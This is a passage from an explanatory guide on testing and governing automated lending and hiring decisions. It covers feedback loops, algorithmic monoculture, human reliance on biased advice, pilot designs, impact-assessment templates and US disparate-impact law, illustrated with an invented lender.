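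These results depend on assumed score changes and cover only one round of lending. The model also assumes that a refusal does no harm. Suppose refused applicants turn to payday lenders and lose 20 points on average. A loan that lowers the expected score by 15 points would then be better for them than a refusal. Before using the model, the lender should find out what happens to the people it turns away, for example by checking, with their permission, a sample of their credit files a year later.

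Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that lets the user cap the probability of a model with unfair long-term effects. Methods of this kind need data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, and many lenders do not collect it.

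### When decisions become training data

A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data that later versions learn from. Suppose the invented lender releases its model without fixing its payment software. The model approves 900 borrowers from group B, of whom 810 repay and 90 default. The software wrongly records 10% of the good payers, 81 people, as defaulters, which raises the recorded default rate to 171 ÷ 900 = 19%. The rate in group A is 10%, the same as the true rate in group B. The next model will learn that group B's borrowers are almost twice as risky as group A's.

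The 81 people will also have a false default on their credit files if the lender reports it. If the lender later repairs its software, new labels will be correct, but the old defaults will remain in the files, where other lenders will see them and the lender's own models will use them as inputs. The lender would have to correct its past reports as well as its own database.

The evidence that such loops make bias grow is mostly mathematical. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Ensign and others of software that predicts crime. Police watch a supposedly high-crime neighbourhood more closely, so they record more crime there, and the software sends them back. The earlier result about retraining only on accepted applicants is also a mathematical proof. A lender can't use either result to work out how quickly a loop would develop in its own business, or whether other influences would outweigh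 it. The repair described earlier, lending to a random sample of refused applicants, also weakens a loop.

### One system at many companies

An applicant whom one company wrongly refuses can usually try another, but this works less well if the other company uses the same software. The invented lender refuses 590 of group B's 1,400 good payers, or 42%. If two other lenders wrongly refused good payers equally often but independently, all three would refuse about 105 of the 1,400, or 7%. If all three used the same model and cut-off, they would all refuse the same 590. Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture".

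*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) used data from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The games measured traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. The data covered 3.4 million applicants, 156 employers and 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

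Most people applied only once. Among those who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. If each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4%, or about 21 people, all ten times. The researchers' own comparison, which accounts for differences in rejection rates between positions, also found that more people were rejected every time than would be expected by chance.

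Some of this similarity came from the design of the system. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics reused their results, and 42 of its models served more than one company. But any competent employer would also notice some of the differences between good and bad applicants, so some of the people rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for all the jobs they chose. The researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality to test this.

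Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, described earlier, in which total rejection was about as common as expected by chance. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, which removed a major reason for employers to agree. Employers would probably have agreed to some extent about real applicants even if each had judged them separately.

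The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and each applicant passed at least 52. When the simulation limited people to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Sharing a vendor therefore seems to make a job search longer without excluding anyone from every job, at least with this vendor. Models that read résumés might behave differently, as the overlapping rejections of older applicants in the test by Bone and colleagues suggest.

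Researchers disagree about whether the shared system itself is to blame. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that systems built from shared components will fail the same people more often, but notes that human managers with the same prejudices can produce this pattern. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on a shared system raises the risk of exclusion. Employers also face a trade-off, described in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), between a common ranking that is more accurate and private judgements that are less accurate but independent.

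The pymetrics data also show that checks before release can miss group differences that appear once a model is in use. The company tried to remove such differences from each model. Across all positions, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data to examine separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. One possible reason is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people on whom the vendor tests its model. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, so the true extent of the adverse impact is uncertain.

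### What people do with biased advice

Many companies rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In a 2024 survey, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment with 528 people recruited online in the United States.

Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and catch inattentive participants. In the first round, participants chose without advice. In the next three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate level on the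 bias found in three real language models and also tested an equal bias in the opposite direction.

Participants had to pick three people, so those who chose only qualified candidates had to choose either more White or more non-White candidates. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose more White candidates.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
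| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted severely biased advice only a little. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons of biased advice with neutral advice or no advice were statistically significant. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

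The experiment probably exaggerates how readily recruiters would accept a bad recommendation. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, and nobody's job depended on the result. But a biased model does much of its harm when candidates are hard to rank, as they were in the experiment.

Professionals did not do much better in a European study. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a biased system. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. According to a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system did reduce gender bias in the final decisions, so improving the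 advice helped where human oversight had not.

Other studies found that people do not always defer to software. Judges often override recommendations, and people reading medical scans or checking facts gave AI predictions too little weight. A lender cannot assume that its own staff will either defer to the model or discount it. It also cannot judge its reviews by how often officers disagree with the model. If officers overruled 45% of group B's 1,100 refusals but could not tell good payers from bad ones, they would approve about 266 people who repay and 230 who default, at a loss of about $196,000.

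A better test is which of the model's errors the officers correct. The lender could add old applications with known outcomes to the officers' queue, including some that the model scored too low because of a false default. If officers overrule wrong scores no more often than right ones, the review is not a safeguard. The lender could also ask officers to record their own decision before they see the score. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose fairly evenly when they had no advice, but the experiment did not test whether people who decide first will keep their decision after seeing the advice.

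The evidence for bias training is weaker than some reports suggest. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper it describes, the order of the tasks affected choices overall, but no follow-up comparison was statistically significant. The main shift for Asian candidates was that preference for them in low-status jobs fell by about 13%.

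Human review can also contribute to a feedback loop. If recruiters follow biased advice, their choices enter the company's records as human decisions, and the next model may learn from them. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a person in the process do not address this effect.

### Who gained in field experiments

Some of the best evidence of benefits comes from a recruitment experiment in the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff for other companies. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

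Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to start one and stay at least a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) added in a revised version that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive. The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, so the opinion of experienced staff would have been a poor forecast.

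The higher offer rate could partly reflect how recruiters judged the interviews. They gave AI interviews higher scores, and in the human group they assessed only interviews they had conducted themselves. But if recruiters had just been more lenient toward applicants interviewed by AI, the extra hires would probably have left sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed after a month.

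After an AI interview, recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. If such a test disadvantaged one group, switching to AI interviews could change who gets hired even if the AI treated everyone alike, and checking only the AI would not reveal that effect.

Applicants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of interview, and 78% of those with a choice picked the AI. In a survey, 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the human group. This is encouraging, but it measures what applicants felt, not whether women and men had equal chances of an offer. However, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of interviews. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews,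 which reduced the firm's savings. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes selective reporting harder.

In other settings, taking part can be a larger obstacle. In the first of two field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants to an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who finished may have been the most motivated, or they may have had a quiet room and enough free time. A company that studies only completed interviews will not notice if carers or people with two jobs drop out more often.

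Automated screening can also reduce an existing bias. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a 2022 field study by Pisanelli in which the gap between men's and women's interview invitations was almost two-thirds smaller when a simple language model screened résumés than when recruiters did. A company that rejected such a tool because some gap remained would have kept the larger gap produced by its recruiters.

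In the lending audit by Coots and colleagues, the pricing errors described earlier favoured Black borrowers but cost women money. Cheap credit may not have helped borrowers who later defaulted. The audit compared groups of borrowers under one automated system, so it cannot show whether any group would have done better with a loan officer. To find out, a lender would have to run the old and new processes side by side.

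### Five ways to test a forecast

A team can test its forecast in several ways, which differ in what the team can learn and how many people they put at risk.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest on old applications | Errors and gaps among people with known outcomes | Changes in behaviour, and the outcomes of refused applicants |
| Simulation of later effects | Which assumptions separate a good result from a bad one | Whether those assumptions are true |
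| Silent running beside the old process | Faulty live data, new kinds of applicants, disagreements with staff | How staff and applicants respond to the scores |
| Randomised pilot | Effects that the new process causes | Slow effects, and effects that need wide use |
| Staged release with a stopping rule | Problems that appear as use grows | Small harms in the early stages |

Simulation is most useful for deciding what to measure. In the lender's case, it shows that the 60 extra loans go from helpful to harmful when the repayment rate falls below two-thirds, so that rate matters more than the exact number of approvals. Simulation can be more realistic when the researcher has the actual software. Because each model always gives the same answer for the same data, Bommasani and colleagues could learn what hundreds of models would have recommended, but not whom the employers would have hired.

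In silent running, the new model scores live applications but nobody acts on the scores. Suppose the lender does this with 1,000 applications, and the model disagrees with the loan officers on 150. The officers approve 60 people whom the model would refuse, and the lender will eventually see whether they repay. The officers refuse the other 90, whom the model would approve, so the lender won't learn whether they would have repaid. Silent running can therefore show that the model is too cautious more easily than it can show that the model is too optimistic. It adds no risk for applicants, so it makes sense to do it before any live trial.

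A randomised pilot assigns some applicants to the new process by lot. Its main difficulty is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each arm needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The lender would need about 1,560 applicants from group B in each arm, or 3,120 in total, to detect a rise in the group's approval rate from 45% to 50%, but it has only 2,000. It could detect a rise to 55% with fewer than 800 in total. Detecting the difference in job offers that Jabarian and Henkel found would take about 12,400 applicants per arm, which helps explain why they ran such a large experiment.

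If seeing scores for some cases might change how officers judge all their cases, the lender should assign each branch or officer to a single process. This requires more applicants, because outcomes for people served by the same officer are not independent. Even a well-run pilot cannot show what will happen when competitors buy the same model or after applicants have had years to adapt to it.

Staged release starts with a small share of decisions and expands only if the results stay within limits the team set beforehand. The lender might begin with 20 of the 60 extra loans and stop if ten or more borrowers default. If the true default rate is 30%, this rule will stop the release by mistake about 5% of the time. If the rate is 40%, which would lower borrowers' scores on average, the rule will stop the release only 24% of the time. Even with all 60 loans, the margin of error would be about 12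 percentage points, too wide to tell a 30% default rate from a 40% one.

A small first stage can therefore detect serious failures well, but it can't reliably show whether a modest change helps. For a margin of error of five percentage points, the lender would need about 320 such loans. Checking the results repeatedly as they accumulate also makes false alarms more likely. Five checks, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, so each check needs a stricter limit. Defaults also take months to appear. The lender could pause the release if many borrowers miss their first payment, and wait for the repayment results before expanding.

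## Deciding whether to release, change or stop

Someone has to decide what to do about the results of tests and pilots. The invented lender can release its current model, release the alternative that approves more of group B for the same profit, keep working on both, or leave the decisions to its loan officers.

An impact assessment records the decision to release, change or stop a system, and the reasons for it. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard on the subject, defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering a system's effects on individuals, groups and societies.

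### What the document has to settle

Suppose the lender receives its 10,000 applications over a year and chooses the alternative model. Its assessment might contain these entries:

| Item | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Score applications for personal loans so that applicants get an answer in a day instead of a week. Marketing staff may not use the scores. |
| People affected | Applicants and their families, loan officers, and the district where many customers pay in cash |
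| Evidence | The backtest, a comparison of 200 recorded defaults with shop receipts, and a month of silent running |
| Remaining harms | The model will refuse about 1,370 good payers in group A and 500 in group B, and about 570 borrowers will default. |
| Who accepts them | The head of lending, by name, who can also cancel the launch |
| Route of appeal | Applicants can send in receipts, and an officer who has not seen the score replies within ten working days. |
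| Conditions for withdrawal | Officers take over again if group B's selection rate falls below 45% in any quarter, or if more than a fifth of appeals succeed. |

The conditions for withdrawal are the easiest part to leave vague. A numerical threshold commits the team to act in a way that a promise to "monitor fairness" doesn't, provided the team has checked that the threshold would work. For example, the team could withdraw the alternative model if its quarterly approval rate for Group B falls below 45%. Group B submits about 500 applications a quarter, and the model approves 50% of them. If nothing changes, the observed rate will fall below 45% by chance in about 1% of quarters. If the true rate drops to 42%, the observed rate will fall below the threshold about 91% of the time.

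The appeal rule is weaker, because it covers only people who suspect a mistake and have kept their receipts. The lender therefore needs both.

### Microsoft's form and ISO/IEC 42005

Microsoft wrote its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) for its own product teams and also released it to the public. ISO/IEC 42005:2025, *AI system impact assessment*, is general guidance from two international standards bodies. ISO (2025) sells the 39-page document for 181 Swiss francs, and the law firm CMS summarises it in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*. The standard's advice on timing in the table comes from its final draft.

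| | Microsoft's template | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Teams building a system | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses one |
| Timing | Before development, then yearly, for new uses and before each release stage | The organisation decides, and should reassess before changes to the data, users, purpose or setting |
| Benefits and harms | A table with a row for each kind of person affected | A clause on both, and a taxonomy to work from |
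| High-stakes uses | Fixed triggers, including access to credit, jobs and insurance | The organisation sets its own thresholds |
| Approval | Named reviewers sign | The organisation decides who signs and when it needs outside validation |
| Route of appeal | No field | No separate clause |
| Withdrawal | No field | A clause on monitoring and review |

A small lender would probably find Microsoft's form easier to start with, because its questions are concrete and it marks any credit decision as sensitive. The lender would have to adapt the form if it bought its model from someone else. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* contrasts Microsoft's form with Canadian and US government forms, which are for public agencies planning to use AI. The ISO standard gives more guidance on who does what and when to repeat the work. With either document, the lender should add lines for appeals and withdrawal.

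Neither document sets a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The template is used with Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022), under which teams define release criteria and test the system against them. For systems that allocate loans or jobs, the criteria include a maximum gap between groups, but the team picks the figure. A team that misses its target has to reconsider the design and record any factors that justify the remaining gap, but it does not automatically have to stop. The *Standard* acknowledges that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs".

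ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on managing AI across an organisation, has the same gap. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it requires impact assessments for systems with a high potential impact but leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under ISO/IEC 42005. A company can therefore be certified for following a procedure even if one of its systems is unfair.

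### A benefit to many against a harm to a few

Suppose the lender's officers, working without a model, approve 70% of good payers in group A and 60% in group B. (A real lender could only estimate these rates, because of selective labels.) For simplicity, assume they approve the same number of defaulters as either model.

| | Loan officers | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved in group A | 3,920 (70%) | 4,320 (77%) | 4,230 (76%) |
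| Good payers approved in group B | 840 (60%) | 810 (58%) | 900 (64%) |
| Good payers approved in total | 4,760 | 5,130 | 5,130 |
| Profit | $744,000 | $855,000 | $855,000 |

One way to decide is to add up the gains and losses of each option and choose the one with the largest total. By this method the current model is better than the officers, because it approves 370 more good payers overall, although it approves 30 fewer in group B. The advantage of this method is that it counts everyone equally, including people who never complain, and the company has to state what it is giving up and what it gets in return.

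But many trivial gains can outweigh a few serious losses. If 10,000 applicants each value a quicker answer at $5, the total is $50,000. That exceeds the $30,000 lost by 30 good payers who each lose $1,000 by borrowing elsewhere, yet hardly any of the 10,000 would mind waiting as much as the 30 would mind being refused. The lender could give group B's losses extra weight, but it can't determine the right weight from data. Each loss would have to count more than 13 times as much as a gain in group A (400 ÷ 30) to change the result.

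A floor is a level that nobody may fall below, however much others gain. If the lender sets a floor of approving at least 60% of the good payers in every group, the current model fails and the alternative passes. A floor protects groups that are too small to affect a total. It also avoids a weakness of rules that limit only the gap between groups. The lender could close the current model's 15-point gap in selection rates by refusing 1,200 more people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Microsoft's rules provide for both minimum levels and maximum gaps in quality of service, but only for maximum gaps when a system allocates loans or jobs.

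A floor is hard to set. At 65%, all three options fail, and the rule provides no basis for preferring the alternative model to the officers. A floor for a group's average also does little for individuals, since the alternative model still refuses 500 good payers in group B. Although no lender can promise every good payer a loan, it can promise never to lend so much that the repayments would leave a borrower unable to pay rent, and it can let everyone challenge a false record.

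Comparing a model with the people it would replace keeps a company from rejecting one that is flawed but better than they are, such as the résumé screener in Pisanelli's field study, described earlier. The comparison counts against the lender's current model, which is worse than the officers for group B, and favours the alternative, which is better than the officers for both groups.

This test is too easy to pass when the old process was very bad. If the officers had approved only 40% of group B's good payers, either model would look like progress. Group totals can also hide people who lose out. The current model approves 30 fewer good payers in group B than the officers would, but it might reject 130 whom they would approve and approve 100 whom they would reject. There are also alternatives besides the old process. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026), a method for auditing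 AI projects from outside, includes a public explanation of why the AI system outperforms the alternatives. For the lender, those would include keeping the officers and correcting the payment records.

The lender could apply the three tests in order, first discarding any option that breaches its floor, then any that leaves a group clearly worse off than now, and adding up gains and losses only among the rest. This rules out the current model and leaves the alternative ahead of the officers by 370 good payers. The order is a moral judgement that a critic could reasonably dispute. Without the alternative model, following it would have meant keeping the officers to protect 30 good payers in group B, although 400 in group A would have lost out. The lender therefore has good reason to search hard for a better model before arguing about which group should bear the loss.

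### What staff do with the forms

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation trying to introduce assessments. They sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions between April and November 2023, and also interviewed staff. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates and training, and coached data scientists in person.

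The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One completed only the part of a design form that she needed for her immediate task and skipped the questions on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its assessment afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none. The researchers studied only one organisation and had to rely on notes because they could not record, but several earlier studies they review also warn of box-ticking.

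In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024) found a similar habit among researchers at technology companies. They interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 companies. Some conferences require a statement about a paper's effects on society, and 16 of the 25 started thinking about the statement only when the paper was nearly due.

### Stories for people who see no problem

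Nahar and colleagues concluded that the data scientists lacked motivation rather than guidance. Because of familiar news about biased hiring or sentencing software, they seemed to see fairness as a problem for other people's projects. So the researchers used GPT-4o to write "sticky stories", short accounts of surprising and severe harm that a developer's own system might cause. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses an accessible lift and delays repairs to it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours.

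The software writes the stories by pairing types of harm with people whom developers tend to overlook. It then rewrites them to be less predictable, adds concrete detail and picks the most severe.

The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. Their advertisements mentioned evaluating machine-learning models in general, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about responsible AI. Each participant used a project of their own to answer two fairness questions from Microsoft's form. They answered the first without help. For the second, some saw sticky stories and others saw ordinary stories of similar length that GPT-4o had written from a simple instruction.

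| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first question, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second question, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second answer | 0.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on software that writes code, spent two minutes on the first question and listed no harms. The participant called a sticky story "very implausible" but conceded that such software could work less well for programmers who do not use English.

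Everyone saw the stories second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it cannot easily explain the difference between the two kinds of story. The people who later saw sticky stories were also quicker on the first question, which exaggerates their relative increase, but the difference remained large after the researchers adjusted for this. In practice, stories chosen for their severity may also draw attention to dramatic harms instead of likely ones.

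Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants and nine replied. All six who had seen sticky stories reported changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories had made a definite change. The results are encouraging but weak, because people who had acted on the stories may have been more willing to reply, and nobody inspected their systems.

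### A better form

Deng and colleagues tried to improve the form itself. They worked with the 25 researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment to design a template with 16 questions, examples to prompt ideas, and a final section on who could reduce each harm. Fifteen research interns at one large company then used it on their own projects for a week.

The 15 interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the template. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider negative effects. One began to think about job candidates from minorities, and another planned to change a system for blind people after noticing unintended harms. But eight did not agree that they would use the template again, mainly because it was too long or did not suit their field. There was no comparison group, so the interns might have had some of the same ideas in a week without the template.

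*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes another such test, in which eight AI practitioners and five compliance experts evaluated a completed report on a real system. Studies like these can show whether people find a document clear and useful, but not whether the system becomes fairer.

### Why willing people still do not act

Several of the researchers Deng and colleagues interviewed had noticed a possible harm but could do little about it, so lack of interest is only part of the problem.

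Deadlines were one reason. A team had built image software that recognised only two genders and wanted to fix it before release, but the product manager pressed them to hurry. In another case, a product team trying to meet a quarterly target had already put a model into new features when the researchers published its limitations.

Responsibility for assessing harms was often unclear. Many researchers thought it belonged to product teams because those teams decide how to use the research. Yet some researchers did not know whether a product would include their work, in one case because of confidentiality agreements between teams. A researcher at a financial technology company considered assessments unnecessary because finance is so strictly regulated, but during the session identified ways people might accidentally misuse the work.

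Other researchers lacked the power to insist. One group wrote guidance on facial recognition, but a development team under a different manager ignored it. A junior researcher worried that teenagers might misuse face-swapping software but said nothing to avoid spoiling a manager's enthusiasm. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns.

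There is less evidence about access to the people affected. Researchers who did consider harms tended to think only of existing customers and intended users, and one of the interns felt they could not choose a remedy without talking to users. The interviews show that all these obstacles exist, but not how common they are among teams that build lending or hiring systems.

The remedies researchers have tested do not match the obstacles very well. Stories and templates can help people notice more, but they do not give junior employees more time or authority. Personal coaching had little effect in the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed. One expert told Deng and colleagues that assessments improved drastically once staff knew that their manager and some senior executives would read them. This would be easy to try elsewhere, though the evidence is a single account. Neither study tested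 giving a reviewer the right to stop a launch, paying affected people to take part, or making fairness one of a product team's targets.

### Telling a serious assessment from a formality

Little is known about whether assessments change systems. A few people have reported changes they made or meant to make. There is somewhat better evidence that assessments produce paperwork, because Nahar and colleagues saw it happen, but it comes mainly from one organisation. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a separate form, opens with a warning that an assessment cannot certify a system as completely safe or fair.

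The document should show that the team could have decided differently. Its dates should show that the team began before development and set its limits before it saw the results. At least one finding should have led to a change and a second test. The lender's document would be convincing if it recorded that the current model approved 58% of group B's good payers, below the 60% minimum, and that the team then replaced it. It would be less convincing if it gave only the alternative model's 64%.

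Reviewers can also check whether the person who accepted the remaining harms had the authority to refuse them, and whether the document records objections from the people consulted. The document's length is a poor guide to how careful the assessment was, because a language model can fill in every box of a form in minutes. The plan for withdrawal also has to be workable. Microsoft's rules require teams to state how long it would take to roll a system back everywhere. The lender could switch its model off in an hour, but that would be little use if it had already dismissed the officers who were supposed to take over.

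Outsiders can sometimes read a project's impact assessment. Under its Official Information Act, New Zealand released the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, which uses Microsoft's form. Züger and colleagues also view a project more favourably if third parties can check that the system works as intended.

A company's record over many projects is better evidence of whether it takes assessments seriously than any one document. Suppose serious assessments lead to a substantial change in 30% of projects, while assessments done as a formality do so in 2%. Ten assessments in a row without a substantial change would occur about 3% of the time at a company that takes them seriously, and about 82% of the time at one that does not. These percentages are illustrative, and a company with unusually careful designers would need fewer changes. Even so, a customer or regulator could reasonably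 ask a company which system it last changed or abandoned because of an assessment.

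## What the law requires

Some laws against biased decisions make a company liable for its system's effects, even if it did not foresee them. Others require the company to forecast those effects and record the forecast. A lender can still lose a discrimination case after a careful impact assessment, though a lender that skips the assessment may not have broken any law.

US federal law imposes no general duty on private companies to forecast what a lending or hiring model will do. It has long relied on liability instead, and the federal government has been trying to narrow that liability since 2025. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

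| Law | Type | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act (jobs) | Liability for effects | In force, but the Justice Department interprets it narrowly |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (loans) | Liability for intentional discrimination; liability for effects is in dispute | A regulation ruling out liability for effects took effect on July 21, 2026, and a lawsuit against it is undecided |
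| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Duty to forecast | Repealed before the duty took effect |
| California's privacy regulations | Duty to forecast | In force since January 1, 2026, with until the end of 2027 to assess older systems |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (jobs) | Duty to audit | Enforced since July 5, 2023 |
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Duty to forecast | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

### Disparate impact in three steps

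Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if its effects are unequal and unjustified, even without proof of intent to discriminate. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a power company that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. In 1991 Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

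The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim. Suppose the invented lender uses a model to choose which applicants to interview for branch jobs, and the model selects 60% of group A's applicants and 45% of group B's.

1. A rejected applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The adverse impact ratio here is 0.75. If recruiters can overrule the model, the applicant also has to show that the model produced the gap and the recruiters did not.
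2. The lender must then prove that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, for instance by showing that recruits with higher scores perform better.
3. If the lender succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the lender refuses to adopt.

A ratio below four-fifths is therefore not illegal in itself, and an accurate model is not a complete defence. The third step matters a lot for machine learning because equally accurate models can treat groups differently. But a rejected applicant has to obtain the model and training records from the company through the court.

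Title VII gives applicants some help with the first step. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. An applicant might then not have to identify which of a model's thousand inputs caused the gap.

### The new rule for lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". In April 2026 the CFPB removed the test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The change took effect on July 21. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special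 credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB contends that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lacks the language that supports disparate impact claims under some other discrimination laws, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* explains. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, while ECOA simply forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics.

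Critics point to 50 years in which Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations, accepted the effects test (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The number of objections shows that the change is contested, but has little bearing on what the Act means.

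On May 27, two advocacy groups (the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy) and two companies that help lenders find bias in their models (BLDS and SolasAI) sued the CFPB. The companies have a commercial interest in the result, because lenders buy more testing when they can be liable for unequal effects. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until January 12, 2027. The loser will probably appeal, and the same article suggests that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

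A separate case has not settled whether the Act allows disparate impact claims. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for a credit union in a dispute that included such a claim. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) records that the Chamber had urged the court to rule that the Act does not allow them. A lender can win such a case because the evidence against it is weak, so the outcome alone does not show that the court accepted the Chamber's argument.

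For now, the CFPB will not treat the invented lender's 0.75 ratio by itself as a violation of the Act. A rejected borrower could still sue and ask a court to interpret the Act differently, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The lender might have a defence, because the Act protects companies that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. That defence would be much weaker for loans refused before July 21, when the effects test was still in the regulation.

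Intentional discrimination also remains illegal, so a lender may not deliberately use postcodes as a substitute for race. It must still give refused applicants specific reasons. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that law covers mortgages and not most personal loans. State laws may go further. The false defaults in the invented lender's records could also cause legal trouble, because federal credit reporting law requires lenders to investigate disputed information they have sent to credit bureaus and correct any errors.

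### The Justice Department's opinion on hiring

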